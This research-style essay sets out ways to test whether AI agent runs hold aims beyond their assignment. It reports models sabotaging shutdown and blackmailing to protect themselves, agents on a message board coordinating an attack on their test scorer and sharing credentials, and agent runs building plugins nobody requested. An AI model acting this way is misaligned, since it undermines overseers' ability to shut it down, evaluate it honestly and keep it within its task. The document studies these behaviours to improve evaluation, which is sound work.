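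A defender of the plugin system could reply that a quiet week is the best time to prevent future bugs. The investigator can address this by telling the runs that another team will handle every later bug and test failure. The runs may also have several reasons. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good to friends and to get a tax deduction, when no single benefit would be enough. If the donor got one of these benefits without giving, the other two might still be enough reason to give. Similarly, a run might build plugins partly to prevent bugs and partly because the notes list them as the next step, so the 13 restarts don't show that the task played no part.

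The change may also affect more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that the model had meant to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made the model recognize what the text was or give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, closing every bug could lead a run to infer that the maintainer now wants new features.

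### Inertia as a rival explanation

The 13 restarts may not be evidence of a second aim. A run that finds a half-finished plugin loader and a list of next steps may just do the next step, especially when every bug is closed and it has nothing else to do.

Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case from earlier research on CoinRun, a video game where an agent has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put it in front of the agent instead, the agent ignored it and went to the end, so getting the coin wasn't enough to explain where the agent went. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route. The first agent had seemed to be going for the coin only because the coin had always been at the end of the level.

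To measure inertia in the library, the investigator can leave a second half-finished job of about the same size that no longer serves a purpose, such as support for an old operating system that the maintainer has since dropped. If 12 of 20 restarts work on that job, the 13 that worked on the plugin system are about as many as any unfinished job would get. If only two do, runs choose the plugin system for some reason besides its being unfinished.

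Blocking the next step would also help. Suppose the notes say to load plugins from a folder, and the investigator makes that impossible. A run working down a list will probably skip the item or stop, but if the run has the goal of letting other programmers add features, it should look for another way to do that, such as providing a function they can call. The more often runs find another way to get the same result, the less plausible inertia becomes as an explanation.

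### A different assignment

Next, the investigator keeps the code and notes the same but changes the nightly instruction to "translate the documentation". Suppose that 8 of 20 restarts still build plugins. Those eight runs never received the old instruction, so it can't be why they built plugins unless the notes repeat it. They are therefore better evidence of independence than the 13.

Some of the eight may still be doing their new job. If the documentation describes a plugin command that doesn't work yet, a careful translator might finish the command first. The investigator should read those commits and exclude any that the translation required.

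The fall from 17 to 8 is too large to attribute to chance (a drop of 0.45 in the share of runs that continued, with an interval of about 0.18 to 0.72). The plugin work may have served the old task, or the translation may have used up the time. In the earlier restarts without any instruction, 15 of 20 runs continued, so removing the old task led to two fewer continuations and assigning a new one led to seven fewer still. Most of the fall therefore probably comes from competition with the new work, which fits inertia as well as it fits a weak independent aim. Longer nights would help distinguish the two, because we could see whether runs with time left after translating returned to the plugins.

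The result holds only for the model tested, because Menon and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how readily they drop an old goal when the prompt changes.

### A bug that can be fixed only by deleting the plugin loader

If a run works on plugins only as a means to fewer bugs, it should give them up when they get in the way. To test this, the investigator can write a bug report whose only good fix is to delete the plugin loader, and say in the instruction that this bug matters more than all the others.

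Suppose that 18 of 20 restarts delete the loader and two keep it, leaving the bug open. Keeping it is hard to explain as service to the task, provided the runs in those two restarts understood the report. The 18 deletions are weaker evidence that the loader only served the task, because an agent can have an aim of its own and still rank it below its instructions. A person who gives up a hobby to meet a deadline still has the hobby. If, over the next few nights, several runs in those 18 restarts start building a replacement loader that avoids the bug, the aim has survived.

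The investigator can also vary the harm done by keeping the loader, from a spelling mistake in an error message to a fault that destroys users' data. If runs keep the loader when that means accepting a spelling mistake but never when it means losing data, they treat the plugin system as slightly important in itself.

### Scoring two goals against the whole record

These tests need restarts. With only the record of a chain, an investigator can still ask which goal predicts its choices better. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a candidate goal with utility U, it is

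MEG(U, π) = max over πᵤ of E [ Σ ( log πᵤ(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions D. Pa is what the agent can observe when it makes a decision, and n is the number of options. Each πᵤ is a model of an agent that pursues U with a certain level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. The score uses the skill level that fits best and measures how much better that model predicts the decisions than guessing does.

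In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always does, the score is 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options.

For the library, suppose the investigator sorts the 34 nights from night 7 to night 40 by the main work done:

| | Bugs and tests | Plugins | Other work |
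|---|---|---|---|
| 24 nights with an open bug or failing test | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 quiet nights | 0 | 8 | 2 |

One candidate goal is the assigned task alone. It favours work on bugs and tests when there is some to do, and has no preference on quiet nights. The best-fitting model gives the favoured option a probability of 20/24 ≈ 0.833 and each of the others 0.083, so the score is

20 ln(0.833) + 4 ln(0.083) − 24 ln(1/3) ≈ 12.78

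The other candidate is the assigned task on busy nights and the plugin system on quiet ones. The runs chose what it favours on 28 of the 34 nights, so its score is

28 ln(0.824) + 6 ln(0.088) − 34 ln(1/3) ≈ 17.35

The difference of 4.57 means this record is almost 100 times as probable under the second goal as under the first (e^4.57 ≈ 97). A goal of building plugins every night would score almost nothing, because the runs chose plugins on 11 of the 34 nights, about as many as guessing would produce. With several chains, the investigator would average their totals before choosing the skill level. The calculation is simple only because it treats each night as a separate choice. If tonight's work affects next week's bugs, the investigator has to know what would have followed from other choices, which usually means trying them.

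Nearly all the difference comes from the ten quiet nights, when the runs had no assigned work. A chain with no quiet nights could have had the same second aim without showing it in this comparison.

A high score for the plugin system also doesn't show that the runs pursued it for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a final goal only through certain intermediate results, the agent scores at least as high for those results as for the final goal. If the work on quiet nights could prevent bugs only through plugins, runs whose only goal was preventing bugs would still score high for plugins. The scores can show that plugins are among the things the chain pursues, but finding out why requires changing the task.

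The scores depend heavily on which goals the investigator compares. Any agent that behaves predictably gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it did, so the investigator has to fix the candidate goals in advance and define them by results. Vague goals get low scores even when the agent pursues them well. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that an optimal agent's score fell as they enlarged the target area, because the target became easier to reach. "Improve the library" would score poorly for the same reason, since almost any competent work satisfies it.

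*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is a serious objection to asking how goal-directed a chain is in general, but a weaker one to comparing two named goals on the same 34 nights. Even then, another investigator who sorted the work differently could get a different answer.

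### July agents that risked their own tests

On OpenAI's message board, the assigned test and the shared projects sometimes conflicted, though nobody had arranged it. Wijk and colleagues describe how recruiters persuaded agents to risk their own tests in experiments for the group.

One agent that agreed still had a very large budget, and it worried that ending its run early would help the team but forfeit its own chance. Others urged it to go ahead, and it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A second agent promised to join an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. A recruiter argued that the agent had nothing to lose and that the result would spare hundreds of others. The agent noted that its gut was against throwing away the remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have given in, though the investigators could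 not confirm that it went through with it.

Both agents believed that their tests were already lost, so favoring the group's project doesn't show that they valued it above the assignment. They had seen the correct flag without solving the task and, like others on the board, wrongly expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. They may therefore have given up tests they could have passed, but their intentions depend on what they believed. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead, but did not mean to kill anyone at that moment.

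An agent that gives up something it considers worthless hasn't shown that it values anything else very highly. The choice is still some evidence of another aim, because an agent that cared only about its own pass would have no reason to help once it could no longer pass. Obedience could also explain the choice. One volunteer for such an experiment reasoned, "We should obey collective."

By contrast, the agent that invented the experiments on the scorer thought it could still pass, and it dropped out after estimating the risk to its own test at perhaps more than 20% and the possible gain at less than 5%. These cases suggest that agents helped the group when they thought they had little to lose. But there are only a handful of cases, and AI agents picked them out of very long transcripts. A better comparison would take every request for a volunteer and check whether agents that still hoped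 to pass refused more often than those that had given up.

Other evidence suggests that the agents shared an aim. If each had cared only about its own test, some would probably have left the general research to others or tried to get others to work on their particular task. Wijk and colleagues looked for this kind of free-riding and didn't notice any, although agents did prefer work that would also help them. The closest example of an agent helping others without benefiting itself is in Cotra's account, where an agent that had solved its own test still checked a shortcut for the others.

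The newcomer that organised much of the board's work behaved more like an agent choosing means to an end. It had other agents look for a link between Hugging Face and the test programs, though it doubted there was one, and apparently lost interest when they found nothing. An agent that cared about the attack only for the test would probably lose interest then, but this one may simply have stopped running. It was also not one of the attack's main coordinators. The agent that became a leading coordinator gave a broader reason at the outset. It thought that earlier agents' records might contain new ideas even if they contained no solution, and that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem".

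### The reasons agents gave for joining the attack

It would be much easier to ask what the agents thought they were doing, and the July transcripts include their reasoning. Here is the full list of tags that an AI model gave the 100 agents from the attack's busiest hour, with several tags allowed for each:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
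| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program their test targeted | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The 100 agents have 367 tags between them, nearly four each, and the overlaps make the tags hard to use. Only three agents lacked the tag for wanting information about the scorer, so at least 18 of the 21 that wanted to help their peers must also have wanted that information. The table therefore shows no sizeable group that joined purely to help others.

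The 97 also doesn't show that agents were thinking only of their own tests. Knowing how the scorer worked would have helped every agent on the board, so an agent would get the tag whether it wanted a pass for itself or for everybody. To tell these motives apart, someone would have to record whom each agent expected to benefit.

The classification itself is also weak. The investigators did not check the tags closely, and they report no second rater to compare with the AI model. Even perfect tags would record only the reasons agents wrote down. An agent may leave out a reason it takes for granted, and the reasons it gives may have little to do with what it did.

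### Removing a stated reason and resampling

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a stated reason affects a decision, using a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair, apparently to protect itself. For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail, then had the model continue 100 times from each sentence.

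Cutting a sentence once isn't enough, because the model may have the same thought again a few lines later. So the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and counted how many attempts that took. They then compared the model's final choices in the original reasoning with those in versions where the idea never returned:

importance = D [ p(choice | idea absent from here on) ‖ p(choice | sentence present) ]

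D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of choices have the same probabilities and grows as they differ.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect, with importance scores of about 0.001 to 0.003, and one to four attempts were enough to remove them. Sentences in which the model formed a plan mattered more. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival was mostly rationalisation after the fact.

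That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. Removing the sentence doesn't remove whatever led the model to write it, which could still affect the choice in other ways. The same paper shows that a model's reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and picked 40 pieces of reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the opening sentences of each into a prompt with no hint. The more of the reasoning they pasted in, the more often the model chose the professor's answer, and usually no single sentence was responsible for the change.

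A run working on the library might write that plugins will reduce bug reports, but build them just as often when that thought is absent. An investigator can test this by resampling from the sentence about bug reports and keeping only the continuations in which the idea doesn't come back. Or the run might be following the note from night 6 without ever mentioning it. The investigator can test this by pasting the run's reasoning, a little at a time, into a run that never saw the note.

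Investigators should let the model produce the replacement sentences. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences they had written themselves or taken from other contexts, the models often ignored them, and the effects were close to zero. Replacements the models generated at that point in their own reasoning changed their behaviour much more. An investigator who edited a run's reasons by hand could therefore conclude too quickly that the reasons didn't matter.

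In July, one agent continued the attack, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Resampling with each reason removed in turn could have shown whether either one mattered. But this requires the model that produced the reasoning, and OpenAI has restricted access to it.

### Apparent aims that come from unclear instructions

Sometimes a second aim disappears when somebody clarifies the first. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. Some people thought this looked like a drive to survive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*.

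Partway through the problems, the model learned that asking for the next one would shut it down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted it as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes. It complied in 84% when the instructions warned that a shutdown message might come and told it to comply. In the remaining episodes, the model reasoned about finishing the task or saving its work. Once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied every time, even when they added that it would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified instructions.

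Another variation has much the same effect as giving the model the result of its task. The researchers used the original, unclarified instructions but sent the shutdown message only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied in every episode. If they had been resisting in order to survive, they should have resisted after finishing the maths too. This is better evidence than the result from the clarified prompt, because the researchers didn't tell the models which aim to put first.

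A commenter on the post objected that the clarified prompt showed only that models prioritize explicit instructions over avoiding shutdown. The commenter argued that a model that resists shutdown in order to finish its work is already reasoning in the worrying way, and that an instruction that stops it in one case won't cover all the others. Nanda replied that this was a narrow kind of resistance that lasts only while shutdown would interfere with the particular task. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the results can't rule out a mild preference for survival. Gemini also often reasoned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle, so it may not have believed that anything was at stake.

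Clarification doesn't always work so well. Palisade's own clearer prompts reduced resistance but didn't end it. Its later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, whose behaviour depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer might expect it to carry most weight.

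The library's instruction has this kind of gap because it doesn't cover what a run should do when there is nothing to fix. The investigator could add, "If every test passes and no bugs are open, stop." If only one of 20 restarts then builds plugins on quiet nights, instead of 13, the runs had probably been filling a gap in their instructions, and the maintainer has an easy fix. As with the shutdown experiments, though, the runs may still lean towards plugins whenever an instruction leaves room for them. If ten restarts still built plugins, unclear wording would no longer be a good explanation.

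### What a later run can know about an inherited aim

Suppose the investigator asks the run on night 30 why it is building a plugin system, and it answers that the maintainer requires one. The run may have read this in the notes, where an earlier run had moved the plan under the heading "Requirements". The answer would be wrong about who started the project, but it could still pass the resampling test, because the run might stop building plugins if it no longer believed that the maintainer wanted them.

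No improvement in honesty or self-knowledge would fix this. Consider two histories of the library. In one, the maintainer wrote the plugin line on night 6, and in the other a run did, but both leave the same files, notes and instruction by night 30. In the notation used earlier, o, m and Q are identical, so for the same model

P(answer | maintainer wrote the line) = P(answer | a run wrote the line)

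and the answer can't help to tell the histories apart. Sending the question to the model that ran on night 6 is no better, because a new run of it has no memory of that night. It can read the old transcript, if one survives, but so can the investigator.

The July newcomer acted mainly because the founder had told it that the scorer would check how agents obtained their flags, as the board mistakenly believed. The newcomer could accurately explain why it wanted to get past the check, but its explanation wouldn't have revealed that the check didn't exist.
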